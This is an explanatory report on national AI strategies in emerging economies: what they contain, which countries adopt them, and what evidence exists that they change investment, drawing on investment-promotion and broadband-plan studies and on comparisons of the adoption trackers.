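# National AI strategies in emerging economies: what they contain, who adopts them, and whether they change investment or outcomes

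## What a national AI strategy is and what it would mean for one to work

A national AI strategy is a published government document that sets goals for artificial intelligence (AI) across a country and names ways to reach them. Most open with a vision, name a few priority sectors such as health or farming, and then cover skills, research, data, computing power and ethics. Low- and middle-income countries have published most of the recent ones. Their governments hope to attract investment, build some capability at home and prepare to regulate AI.

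In Nigeria, for example, more than 120 researchers and representatives of companies and civil society drafted the strategy at a four-day workshop held by the communications ministry and several partner organisations. The government published it in August 2024. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya (2025), in *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook for officials who have to write a strategy, describe the process as unusually inclusive. Whether anything changes in a country after publication depends a good deal on what one counts as a strategy and as a result.

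### Strategies and the documents around them

Early reviewers defined a national AI strategy loosely. Global Partners Digital, in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (2020), described it as a document, normally a government's, that lays out a broad approach to AI. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and territories and needed a stricter definition, which required a document to deal only with AI and to cover the whole country. They therefore left out Canada's AI strategy for its federal civil service, which covers only one employer. They kept texts with titles such as "action plan" or "policy framework" if these met both conditions.

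Four other kinds of document sit close to a strategy, and people often mix them up with it.

- **Action plan.** This is a document that turns a strategy into tasks with dates, responsible bodies and, sometimes, money. Rwanda's National AI Policy (a strategy in all but name) contains one. Its summary for the skills priority has six tasks, among them a skills gap assessment and an apprenticeship scheme, each with a lead institution and a place in the fiscal years from 2023/24 to 2027/28.
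- **Law.** A law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce. Companies that breach the European Union's AI Act face fines. A strategy normally creates no duties of this kind, even after a cabinet has approved it.
- **Ethics charter.** A charter states principles, such as fairness or transparency, and leaves the means open. The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, is the text that governments most often borrow from. Appaya and Ng (2024), in *Global Trends in AI Governance*, put national AI principles and non-binding international agreements under "soft law", which adapts easily but gives nobody a right to enforce.
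- **General digital strategy.** Here AI is one technology among several, next to broadband, online public services and digital skills. Malaysia's Digital Economy Blueprint of 2021 is one, and Malaysia also has a separate AI roadmap that covers 2021 to 2025.

Even careful readers disagree about which countries have a national AI strategy. Chatham House, the London research institute, discusses Vietnam's 2021 AI strategy, while Faveri and Bhasin list Vietnam among the countries still preparing one. On the OECD.AI page *AI Risk & Accountability*, Parr, Laws, Williams and colleagues (2025) described New Zealand in October 2025 as the last member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, to publish a national strategy. Faveri and Bhasin, who followed events to the end of that year, list New Zealand's strategy as in progress.

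A country can have an AI policy without having an AI strategy. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya think a government can do the same work inside a digital strategy or through sector rules and guidance, and they do not presume that every country needs a separate AI document. They think a stand-alone document suits countries that already have some central leadership and agreement between levels of government.

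### Which countries count as emerging economies

In this report, an emerging economy is a country that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. Every July the Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per head in the previous calendar year, measured in US dollars and adjusted to smooth out exchange rate swings. In the 2025–26 list, the high-income group began above $13,935 a head, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2025). Low- and middle-income countries vary widely. Rwanda is low-income. In the July 2026 list, India is lower-middle income, and China, Brazil, Mexico and Türkiye are upper-middle income, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped*.

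Countries also change income groups, sometimes because of revised statistics rather than growth. In the 2026 update, Jordan rose to upper-middle income largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found that the economy was nearly 10 percent larger than previously estimated. Togo left the low-income group mainly because new census results cut its estimated population by 11.7 percent (World Bank, *Who moves up and why?*, 2026). Researchers who compare AI policy across income groups therefore have to say which year's list they use, and a country that moved up after adopting a strategy may have done so because of a statistical revision.

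China meets the income test but is otherwise a poor fit for the group. It published a strategy in 2017, years before most countries at its income level. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports that China had 85 state-backed AI supercomputers by 2025, while South Asia, Latin America, and the Middle East and North Africa had no more than eight each. An investment-weighted average of emerging economies that included China would mostly reflect China.

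The Gulf states are rich, and the World Bank (2025) classifies Bahrain, for instance, as high-income, although commentators often group them with emerging economies and they compete for many of the same foreign investors. Gulf governments can pay for data centres out of state wealth, which most governments in Africa or South Asia cannot do. Success in the Gulf is therefore weak evidence about what a strategy would do for those governments, and the Gulf states are useful only as a comparison.

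### A short history

Canada's Pan-Canadian AI Strategy of 2017 was, by most accounts, the first, and China and Finland followed in the same year. Until about 2019, a fairly small group of technologically advanced states, most of them rich, set the pattern, with research funding, plans to train and keep talent, and broad ethical commitments. The OECD's *AI policies and initiatives*, a 2019 book chapter, noted that many governments wanted to raise productivity and competitiveness. The pace picked up after 2020, and new adopters were increasingly poorer countries. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy at the end of 2020 and 95 at the end of 2025, and according to Stanford HAI, emerging economies produced more than half of the new strategies in 2024. This shift is partly because nearly every rich country already had a strategy. Several early adopters have since written second versions,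 which put more emphasis on computing power, control over national data, and safety.

### From a text to an outcome

A national AI strategy can affect a country only through a chain of other events, roughly as follows.

1. The government publishes the document.
2. It sets aside a budget and puts a ministry, council or office in charge.
3. That body starts a programme (a training scheme, a tax break, a shared computing centre), or parliament passes a law.
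4. Companies, lenders or the state itself invest.
5. People and firms use AI more or better, workers gain skills, new companies form, and universities do more research.

Much of what emerging economies hope to gain from an AI strategy depends on investment, especially foreign direct investment (FDI). FDI is investment that gives a foreign company lasting control or influence over a business or facility in the country. Statisticians usually set the threshold at 10% of the voting power. FDI would include a data centre that an American cloud company builds and owns in Kenya, but not a Kenyan bank's subscription to that company's software or a foreign fund's purchase of a few shares.

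A government can complete one of these steps and fail at the next. If it had a 70 percent chance of completing each of the four steps after publication, and the steps were independent, it would complete all four about a quarter of the time. The 70 percent figure is invented for illustration.

The second step can look complete on an organisation chart even when the institutions are not yet able to do their work. Egypt set up a National Council for AI in 2019, but it relies on existing regulators to apply the policy, and one of them, the Personal Data Protection Center, began operating only in late 2025. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which describes the Egyptian case, also warns of "AI-washing", in which governments create AI institutions without the resources to change anything in practice. Only about one in ten low-income countries has a dedicated AI agency, compared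 with 39 percent of high-income countries.

Rwanda's skills plan has a different weakness. It aims for a highly skilled workforce, but its main indicator is the number of professionals trained in data and AI. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, who praise the plan for its clarity, elsewhere distinguish outputs (what a project delivers) from outcomes (the immediate effects of that delivery) and impacts (the longer-term changes that follow). By that distinction, the number of people trained is an output. Rwanda could meet its target even if the graduates emigrate or find no employer who wants their skills. The indicator is still worth keeping because people can at least check it, but a good score wouldn't show whether the plan had achieved its aim.

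Investment does not guarantee the last step either. A foreign company can build a data centre that serves customers abroad without making local firms any better at using AI. Getting better at AI can also mean different things, and the World Bank distinguishes between adopting existing tools, adapting them to local languages and conditions, and advancing the technology by building frontier models. It expects the largest benefits from adaptation and considers building frontier models unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. A government that spends its AI budget on a national model might therefore complete every step from budget to investment and still do little for farmers or clinics. Even well-chosen programmes need reliable electricity, decent schools and data in local languages, and the AI ministry does not control most of these.

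AI use can also rise in a country with a strategy for reasons unrelated to the strategy. Middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic within six months of its launch in November 2022. No strategy written before the launch could have planned for this, and people needed no programme or subsidy to open an account.

### What is in the texts, who adopts them, and what changes afterwards

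Researchers have studied what national AI strategies contain, which countries adopt them, and what effects they have. These questions differ a lot in difficulty.

Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies and marked whether each contained a given goal, measure or principle, copying out the supporting passage so that another reader could check it. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) compared 25 countries on eight dimensions, including public funding. Such studies are solid evidence about intentions. They cover the first step of the chain, and a little of the second where a strategy names a sum of money.

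Dates are mostly enough to establish which countries have adopted a national AI strategy and when. Some borderline cases, such as Vietnam, are disputed, but they do not change the overall pattern.

The effect of a strategy is much harder to establish, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the strategy, and nobody can observe the second. Suppose AI investment in a country was $100 million the year before its strategy and $180 million three years later. Worldwide spending on AI rose steeply over the same period (private investors in the United States alone put in $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI). If investment in similar countries without a strategy rose by 60 percent, then $160 million of the $180 million would probably have come anyway. Researchers can make this subtraction with a method called difference-in-differences,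 which compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that had not.

That leaves $20 million, and the strategy may not have caused even this, because governments choose when to adopt one. A minister who knows that a cloud company is about to build may publish a strategy to welcome it. Investment can also come well before the strategy. In Britain, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a database of government policies, the government and the AI industry agreed a deal worth nearly £1 billion in April 2018, and the national strategy followed in 2021. A researcher who took 2021 as the starting point would credit the strategy with whatever the earlier deal produced after that year. In poorer countries, UNESCO, the World Bank and bilateral donors help many governments draft their strategies, and some of these bodies also finance digital projects.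 Spending may then rise after adoption because a donor is interested in the country, and that interest would also explain the strategy.

Treating countries without a strategy as untouched by policy may also understate the effect of policy, because some of them pursue AI through a digital plan, as Bjurman Bergman and Appaya acknowledge. Ministers' timing probably biases estimates in the other direction, but there is no general reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. For the strategies that Nigeria and Zambia published in 2024, or Kenya in 2025, most of the results that would count as success could not have appeared yet. Egypt, for example, needed about six years to get from a national council to a working data protection centre.

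## Why a strategy might attract investment, and why it might not

If publishing a national AI strategy attracts investment, it does so by changing what investors expect, what officials do or what donors pay for, since the document itself does not connect power lines or train engineers.

### How a document could reach an investor

*Roll out the Red Carpet and They Will Come* (Harding and Javorcik, 2010) draws on the experience of former site-selection consultants to describe how companies usually choose where to build abroad. A company starts with a list of 8 to 20 countries: the most popular destinations, some countries near its existing operations, and a few outsiders that it may not yet take seriously. It cuts the list to five or fewer, usually without visiting any of them, so it relies on information it can find from a distance. It then visits the remaining countries and makes its final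 choice based on sites, costs, the business climate and incentives.

An AI strategy might get a country that investors would otherwise overlook onto their long list of locations, because it shows in one place which sectors the government wants to develop. It probably adds little for a country like India, which investors would consider anyway, or for any country at the final stage of selection.

A strategy could matter more through its effect on officials. A foreign company that builds a data centre needs a grid connection, land, import clearance for its servers and a legal basis for handling personal data, and may have to get these from four different agencies. The World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that agencies working separately on AI send mixed signals to firms and investors. If a strategy settles which agency does what, the company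 may wait less.

Publishing a strategy also commits a government to its targets, since journalists and opponents can quote them and their dates. But this commitment may be weak. The Broadband Commission (2013), a body of the UN's telecommunications and education agencies, reviewed national plans for high-speed internet and found that some targets set before 2009 had been too optimistic. Most of the governments concerned kept the target and postponed the date.

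Investors who need years to recover their money also care about future rules. A government can reduce their uncertainty by stating in its strategy, for example, that it will apply its existing data protection law to AI and does not plan a licensing scheme. Promising a "comprehensive AI law" with no content or date could increase that uncertainty. Even a clear statement is not law, and the next government can drop it.

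Finally, a strategy that lists projects gives donors something to fund. This may be the most direct way for a strategy to bring in money, though grants and development loans are not foreign direct investment.

### When a signal is believable

Most of these effects depend on whether outsiders believe the document. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) set out the standard argument about when they should. An employer can observe an applicant's education but not the applicant's ability. Spence asked when the employer could learn anything about ability from education.

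In Spence's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, regardless of education. Getting an amount *y* of education takes money and effort worth *y* for the less productive workers, but only *y*/2 for the more productive ones. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains from stopping between zero and the threshold, so each worker chooses one or the other.

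- A less productive worker gets 2 − *y\** with the education and 1 without it, and so stays out if *y\** is above 1.
- A more productive worker gets 2 − *y\**/2 with it and 1 without it, and so takes it if *y\** is below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. With a threshold of 1.5, education would leave the less productive workers with 0.5 and the more productive ones with 1.25, compared with the 1 that either group gets without it. The employer later sees that the educated workers are more productive and keeps paying them more. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

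Like an employer assessing a job applicant, an investor can't directly observe how committed a government is. Outsiders can see some facts about a country that its government can't change, such as its location, which Spence calls indices. A government chooses its strategy, so the strategy can be a signal, but it is informative only if an uncommitted government would find it harder to produce. Drafting a strategy costs committed and uncommitted governments about the same, and help from donors lowers that cost.

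Funding a strategy shows a government's intentions better than publishing one does. A government that means to run a training programme loses little by budgeting for it, while one that doesn't must take the money from something it prefers. Harding and Javorcik cite a related argument by Bond and Samuelson (1986) that highly productive countries should use tax holidays as signals to foreign investors.

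The job applicants in Spence's model enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. Governments, however, deal with investors for decades, and an investor can check whether a government carried out its last digital plan. A country that carried out its previous plans can therefore gain more from a new strategy than one that shelved them, even if the two strategies are identical.

### A worked example

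Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a government is committed to its AI plans and will deliver them. Suppose also that 90 percent of committed governments publish a strategy, and so do 70 percent of uncommitted ones. All these numbers are invented. After publication, the investor's estimate should be

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.74,

or about 24 percent. The same calculation for a funded programme, which 60 percent of committed and 10 percent of uncommitted governments are assumed to have, gives 60 percent.

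| Action | Committed governments that take it | Uncommitted governments that take it | Chance of delivery if the investor sees it | Chance of delivery if the investor does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a strategy | 90% | 70% | 24% | 8% |
| Funding a programme | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

Publishing a strategy raises the estimate by only four points, but failing to publish one lowers it by twelve. Once most governments have a strategy, a government may want one mainly to avoid looking worse than its neighbours, which would be a reason to publish even if strategies don't impress investors.

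The result depends heavily on what share of uncommitted governments publish a strategy. If only 30 percent did, publication would raise the investor's estimate to 43 percent. Strategies may have been more informative when few governments had them. Templates and donor help have made them easier to write, and therefore probably less informative.

### Evidence from investment promotion

Researchers have measured the effect of AI policies on inventors, but the closest evidence on foreign investment comes from an older policy, investment promotion. Many countries have a public agency that seeks out foreign investors and helps them set up. Most of these agencies concentrate on a few priority sectors.

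In 2005 Harding and Javorcik surveyed these agencies through the World Bank and asked which sectors each had targeted, and when. Their sample of 124 countries included 97 whose agencies answered and 27 that appeared to have no agency. They used data on American direct investment by country and sector from 1990 to 2004 in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compared changes in investment in targeted sectors with changes in untargeted ones. They also controlled for anything that affected all sectors of a country in a given year, such as a general reform, or one sector worldwide, such as a technology boom.

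In developing countries, targeted sectors received 155 percent more American investment. The median inflow to a sector was $11 million a year, so the increase would be about $17 million. Agencies spent an average of $90,000 on each targeted sector, or one dollar for every $189 of extra investment. The effect took at least a year to appear and then grew. Special incentives for the targeted sectors had no detectable additional effect. Harding and Javorcik found no benefit in industrialised countries.

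Thirty-four agencies reported that past success had influenced which sectors they targeted, so some of those sectors might already have been doing well. But when Harding and Javorcik dropped cases in which past success or failure had guided the choice, the estimate rose. They also found no sign that investment increased before the targeting began.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Harding and Javorcik used logarithms, which are undefined at zero, so they added one dollar to every figure. On that scale, a sector that goes from nothing to a single $1 million project shows a far bigger increase than one that goes from $10 million to $20 million. They also estimate a 68 percent rise in employment in American-owned firms, which suggests a real but smaller effect. Their cost figures are averages, so an agency that doubled its budget might not get the same return on the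 extra money.

Investment promotion had larger effects in countries where American companies had more difficulty getting information and where permits took longer. When Harding and Javorcik tested both factors together in eight versions of their analysis, the measures of red tape were statistically significant in six and the measures of scarce information in four. The margin is narrow, but it suggests that an AI strategy would do more good by speeding up permits than by advertising priorities.

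Harding and Javorcik's findings do not carry over directly to AI strategies. They measured the work of agency staff, who answered enquiries, arranged visits and chased permits. Only six respondents said they chose their sectors because of a national strategy plan, and few AI strategies contain measures to attract investment. A strategy that led an agency to court AI companies might produce similar results, but they would be due mostly to the agency's work.

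Harding and Javorcik also compared sectors within a country. Some of the extra money in a targeted sector could have come from an untargeted one, and their method would count it as a gain. They did not set out to test whether total investment rose, which is what governments usually hope a national AI strategy will achieve.

### Evidence from broadband plans

National broadband plans look more like AI strategies, since they are also government documents with a vision and targets. The Broadband Commission and Cisco, which makes network equipment, studied their effect in up to 165 countries from 2001 to 2011. Countries with a plan had 8.7 more fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people than countries without one (12.7 versus 4), and 18.6 more mobile broadband subscriptions.

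Richer countries are more likely to have both broadband and plans, so the Commission adjusted for income, urbanisation, competition, bank lending, whether a country had a regulator, and differences between countries that don't change over time. This left gaps of 2.5 subscriptions per 100 people for fixed broadband and 7.4 for mobile.

Even these figures are probably too high. The published equation has a term for each country but none for each year. Broadband spread almost everywhere during the decade, so a country that adopted a plan in 2008 would have gained subscriptions anyway, and the estimated effect of the plan may include part of that rise. The Commission acknowledges that the causation may also run the other way, with fast growth in broadband prompting governments to write plans.

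The study also recorded only whether a plan existed, so a funded programme counted the same as an unread report. The Commission recorded regulators the same way and found they had no significant effect. It reasonably cautioned that a yes-or-no variable cannot capture a regulator's quality, and the same caution applies to its positive result for plans.

The public claims were stronger. ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, said in its 2013 press release *New global broadband study* that countries with a clear national vision were "significantly out-performing" those with a more laissez-faire approach. Cisco, which sells network equipment, wrote that introducing a plan "accounts for" the higher figures.

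At most, the study supports the idea that broadband plans and faster roll-out tend to go together. Governments also have more control over broadband than over AI. They license operators and allocate radio spectrum, and they can measure coverage against a target. AI has no single network to roll out, and a company can often serve customers in one country from a data centre in another.

### Power, customers and skills

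A sceptic can accept that investment promotion works and still expect little from AI strategies. On this view, investors go where they find reliable power, good connections, a large market and skilled workers, and differences in these are too big for a document to overcome. Signals matter for what outsiders can't see, such as a government's intentions, but investors can check most of these conditions directly, including how often the power fails.

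Sub-Saharan Africa has large gaps in electricity and basic education. According to the World Bank, 32 percent of rural schools there had no regular electricity in 2024, and 89 percent of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. Demand for AI is also lower in poorer countries. By April 2025, almost a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT. In lower-middle-income countries the share was 4.7 percent, and in low-income ones it was only 0.7 percent.

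Even a funded plan may attract few investors where the market is small, as Finland's broadband plan shows. The government and its partners offered to pay about two-thirds of the cost of connecting sparsely populated areas. The Broadband Commission reported that operators bid for only half of the projects put out to tender and that the large national companies showed little interest. Finland is rich and well governed, so a poorer state with an unfunded plan should not expect to do better in places where few customers can pay.

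Harding and Javorcik's results are compatible with this view, because their method removes the effects of whatever all of a country's sectors share, including most of the effect of its power supply and market size. Promotion may help a country make the most of its position without changing it much. An extra $17 million in a sector is also small compared with the more than $750 billion that the World Bank expects the biggest American AI companies to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

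The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt AI first, then adapt it, and leave advancing it for later, because each step takes more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said in a press release that these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI (World Bank, 2026).

Simply adopting AI tools can produce bad results. A tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because it followed those countries' medical norms. The Bank instead favours "small AI", which people can use with weak networks and cheap devices. One example is Nuru, a phone app that can work offline and diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers did.

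For governments, this means putting electricity, internet access and schools first, then shared data and affordable computing power for local developers. The World Bank says the basic foundations "arguably matter even more" than the digital ones. It also wants governments to test and buy useful tools for public services, and to rely on voluntary standards and existing laws before writing new ones. Governments that followed this approach would put little effort into attracting a giant data centre.

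The advice has a weakness, which the Bank partly acknowledges. Adapting AI cheaply depends on models that others release for anyone to modify, and the share of notable new models released this way has fallen since 2020. A country that postpones building its own capability could become more dependent on a few foreign companies. For a low-income country, this is still probably a smaller risk than spending its AI budget on a frontier model it can't sustain.

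### Whether the document needs to exist

If foundations matter most, a government could work on them directly without a formal strategy. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya do not think every country needs a separate AI document, and they say possible substitutes include executive orders, voluntary codes and international principles. They suggest that governments periodically reconsider whether a dedicated strategy has become worthwhile. They also point to "no-regrets" investments in digital infrastructure and skills, which are useful even if a country's AI plans fail.

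The best argument for a strategy is that poor states lack coordination as well as electricity, and someone has to coordinate their separate measures. The World Bank calls fragmentation the central obstacle to effective AI policy. Ministries guard their budgets and data, their mandates overlap, and officials have little reason to help with work that will benefit another agency. Drafting a strategy at least forces ministries to discuss who will do what. Helping investors deal with red tape was an important part of why investment promotion worked, so better coordination could plausibly affect investment too.

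But even with a strategy document, someone has to settle disputes between ministers. The Bank recommends that a central body set direction and common standards, and that ministries carry out the work in their own fields. It considers the form of these institutions less important than whether somebody performs the functions. A unit in the president's or prime minister's office can settle disputes, but only while the leader takes an interest. A committee of ministries is cheap, but it tends to be slow and has no staff to carry out its decisions.

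Bjurman Bergman and Appaya think central leadership and agreement help a national strategy work, but the countries that most need coordination lack them. Bangladesh's experience suggests a way around this problem. When the Bank wrote its report, the country's national AI policy was still a draft, and the coordinating bodies it proposed were not yet operating. In the meantime, the government's technology division coordinated AI work by default, with help from a programme that had spent more than a decade putting public services online.

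## Which countries have adopted strategies, and when

By the end of 2025, 95 of the 205 countries and territories that Faveri and Bhasin searched had a national AI strategy. Another 30 were preparing one, and five governments had called for one. The total had been 49 at the end of 2020 and 68 at the end of 2022.

Faveri and Bhasin's totals suggest that governments published strategies more slowly after 2020, at about nine a year compared with about 12 a year up to 2020, although Faveri and Bhasin write that the pace increased. The mix of adopters changed more than the pace did. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. It names Ethiopia, Nigeria, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Jamaica among the recent adopters. Stanford HAI cautions that its data cover what governments have published and that readers should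 treat them as "policy intent rather than actual progress". The same caution applies to the other trackers, which also count documents.

### Adoption by income and region

An appendix to Faveri and Bhasin's paper gives every country's status, so readers can sort the adopters by income, which the paper does not do. The appendix lists 93 adopters and 32 countries with a strategy in progress, while the main text gives 95 and 30. Both versions total 205 with the other groups included, so two countries probably switched groups at a late stage.

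Of the 93 countries with a national AI strategy, 49 are high-income and 44 are low- or middle-income under recent World Bank classifications. There are about twice as many low- and middle-income countries as high-income ones, so their adoption rate is much lower. Roughly three-quarters of high-income countries have a strategy, compared with a third of low- and middle-income countries. Of the 26 or so low-income countries, only Ethiopia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone have one.

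Most of the growth in national AI strategies among emerging economies has therefore been in middle-income countries. The Tashkent Times reports that Oxford Insights, the consultancy whose data Stanford HAI uses, highlighted Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia, all lower-middle-income countries, for formalising their AI plans in 2024.

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, groups countries differently. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* found that about two-thirds of developed countries had a strategy at the end of 2023, and that only six of the world's 89 strategies came from the least developed countries, a UN category of more than 40 poor states. Faveri and Bhasin's list for the end of 2025 includes ten countries from that category, but the two trackers count differently, so the rise from six to ten is only a rough guide.

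The next table groups UN members by region, using their status in Faveri and Bhasin's appendix. Some regions include a few rich countries, such as Singapore and Chile.

| Region | Countries | Have a strategy | Preparing or calling for one | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| South Asia | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Southeast Asia | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Central Asia | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
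| Africa | 54 | 17 | 13 | 24 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| Pacific islands | 12 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Latin America and the Caribbean has almost the same adoption rate as Africa, a little under a third of countries, although it is much richer. Africa also has more countries working on a first strategy.

### Why the counts disagree

Even careful trackers disagree about which African countries have adopted a strategy. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study with information up to April 2026, names 17 that have. Faveri and Bhasin also list 17, but only 14 countries are on both lists. The OECD includes Libya, Tunisia and Zimbabwe, while Faveri and Bhasin instead include Namibia, Sierra Leone and South Africa.

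| Country | Faveri and Bhasin | Another source | Probable reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | None | OECD: adopted in 2025 | One tracker missed or rejected a recent document |
| Tunisia | In progress | OECD: adopted in 2022 | Unclear |
| Zimbabwe | In progress | OECD: adopted in 2023 and again in 2026 | Cabinet approval and launch fell in different years |
| South Africa | Adopted | OECD and Stanford HAI: under development | Only some trackers count a policy framework |
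| Mexico | Adopted | Stanford HAI: under development | The earlier strategy lapsed |
| Nigeria | Adopted in 2024 | OECD: adopted in 2025 | The text has an earlier and a later version |

Drafts cause some of these differences. Nigeria's government first released its text in August 2024, and the OECD cites a version from September 2025. Faveri and Bhasin count Bangladesh as an adopter because of a 2024 document, but the World Bank's 2026 development report describes the country's AI policy as still a draft.

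Approval and launch can also fall in different years. Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a strategy for 2026–2030 in October 2025 and scheduled the launch for March 2026, according to the news site Bulawayo24. The OECD's unexplained entry for 2023 adds a third possible year of adoption. The OECD dates Rwanda's strategy to 2022, while other sources use 2023, when the cabinet approved it. An error of a year hardly affects a world total, but it can make a comparison of investment before and after adoption unreliable.

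Counts also depend on which documents a tracker includes. Faveri and Bhasin exclude digital strategies with a chapter on AI but include policy frameworks, which is probably why South Africa is on their list. The OECD treats South Africa's 2024 framework as a step towards a strategy, and the government has since withdrawn a draft of the full policy. The Mexican administration that published a strategy in 2018 left office the same year, so Mexico may not appear in trackers that count only strategies in force, rather than every strategy ever published.

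Faveri and Bhasin could not obtain the strategies of ten countries that they count as adopters, including Algeria, Ghana and Senegal, so nobody can check from the text whether these documents meet their definition.

World totals also differ. The 2021 edition of Stanford's AI Index counted just over 30 strategies as of December 2020, while Faveri and Bhasin count 49 for the same date. Their count is probably higher because they searched country by country several years later and could find documents that an annual report had missed. A looser definition is unlikely to be the reason, since theirs is fairly strict.

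UNCTAD's figure of 89 for the end of 2023 is too high to fit Faveri and Bhasin's series. If both had counted the same things, only six new strategies could have appeared worldwide in 2024 and 2025, but the OECD dates nine African strategies to those two years. UNCTAD must have counted documents that Faveri and Bhasin leave out. It also uses its labels loosely. Its policy brief *Preparing to seize artificial intelligence opportunities with strategic national policies* (2025) lists the same 89 documents as "policies" instead of "strategies".

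When trackers agree, they are not always independent evidence, because many of them share data. UNCTAD based its figures on the 2024 AI Index. Radu, who counts more than 80 countries with a strategy by mid-2025, combined original data with data from Our World in Data and the OECD. Faveri and Bhasin's list is the most useful for most purposes because it includes a definition and names every country. But the African comparison suggests that their totals are more reliable than their entries for individual countries.

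### Income, size and administrative capacity

Richer countries are more likely to have a strategy, but income leaves a lot unexplained. Sixteen high-income countries on Faveri and Bhasin's list, all with fewer than six million people, had not adopted one by the end of 2025. They include Monaco, Brunei, Panama and the Bahamas. Of the 15 most populous emerging economies, 13 had adopted one. The exceptions were the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had none, and Vietnam, which was still preparing one.

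Size probably matters because writing a strategy takes about the same work in a small country as in a large one. India has many universities, technology companies and specialised officials who want a national plan and can help write it, while Tuvalu has few people to spare to write one and little AI activity to coordinate.

Administrative capacity is harder to separate from income, because richer states usually have better-staffed ministries. *Discursive framing and organizational venues* (2021), a study of AI policy in the Nordic countries, found that differences in the capacity of national organisations helped to explain differences in what governments adopted. Capacity may matter more among countries where it varies more than it does in the Nordic countries, which are all rich and well run, but this is an extrapolation that the study did not test.

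Many of the poorest countries without a strategy are or were recently at war, including Sudan, South Sudan, Yemen and Syria, and their governments have more urgent work. But Ethiopia and Lebanon have strategies despite recent conflicts, and so does Libya, according to the OECD. A government can write a strategy, perhaps with outside help, long before it can carry it out, so weak capacity is probably a bigger obstacle to using a strategy than to adopting one.

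### Neighbours and the African Union

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to others through imitation, competition, advice or pressure. The European Union looks like a clear case, as all 27 members have an AI strategy. *Discursive framing and organizational venues* describes how the European Commission influenced Nordic governments mainly by shaping how they discussed AI, which nudged them towards the Union's approach without legally requiring them to adopt it.

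The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, though it has much less power over its 55 members than the European Union has over its own. Faveri and Bhasin compared the continental strategy with members' national strategies and found that they matched more closely than regional and national strategies do in the European Union or the Nordic-Baltic region. Only two goals in the national strategies were missing from the continental one. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that the continental strategy has been an effective template, and suggest that governments with little AI expertise drew heavily on it.

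By the OECD's dating, eight of the 17 African adopters, including Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and Benin, had a strategy before 2024, so the African Union's text cannot have prompted them. Where an early strategy resembles that text, the African Union may have borrowed from its members, or both may have borrowed from other sources.

The comparison also tends to find matches whether or not anybody copied the regional strategy, because a strategy that mentions nearly every common goal will match most national goals. Some of the shared goals, such as economic growth and benefits to society, are common everywhere. Faveri and Bhasin also cite Kenya's aim of becoming Africa's leading AI hub as reflecting the continent's priorities, but it could just as well reflect competition with Rwanda, Nigeria and Egypt.

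There is little evidence that the African Union's continental strategy, endorsed in 2024, caused governments to write their own, though it may have influenced what later strategies contain. According to the OECD's dates, six African countries adopted a first strategy in 2022 or 2023, and nine did so in 2024 or 2025. This small increase could also have come from the worldwide surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and some of the 2024 strategies were probably well advanced before the African Union endorsed its own.

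Rankings may add some pressure to keep up with neighbours. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who produce Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, say national governments use it as a benchmark. The index covers 195 countries, and one of its six pillars is policy capacity, which includes having a clear national vision for AI. A minister could therefore see a strategy as a fairly easy way to improve their country's rank. Nobody seems to have tested whether this motive leads governments to adopt strategies.

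### Help from donors

Governments can get help drafting a strategy from several sources. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya's World Bank handbook covers the process from setting up a team to launching the strategy. Japan's aid agency, JICA, says in a guide written with the consultancy BCG that it helps partner countries design and carry out national AI strategies. Governments can also use UNESCO's method to assess their country's readiness for AI before they start writing.

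French and British aid bodies helped to organise a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, where senior officials from 12 African countries compared their experience. The OECD's case study draws on the workshop, and the OECD is using the results in a toolkit for governments that make AI policy. Events like this can spread ideas even when donors don't write any part of a country's strategy, because officials learn what their counterparts have done and whom to ask for advice.

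Stanford HAI says technical assistance and policy diffusion play an important role in the spread of strategies, but it does not measure that role or say which agencies helped which countries. It is therefore unclear how much UNESCO or the UN Development Programme contributed overall.

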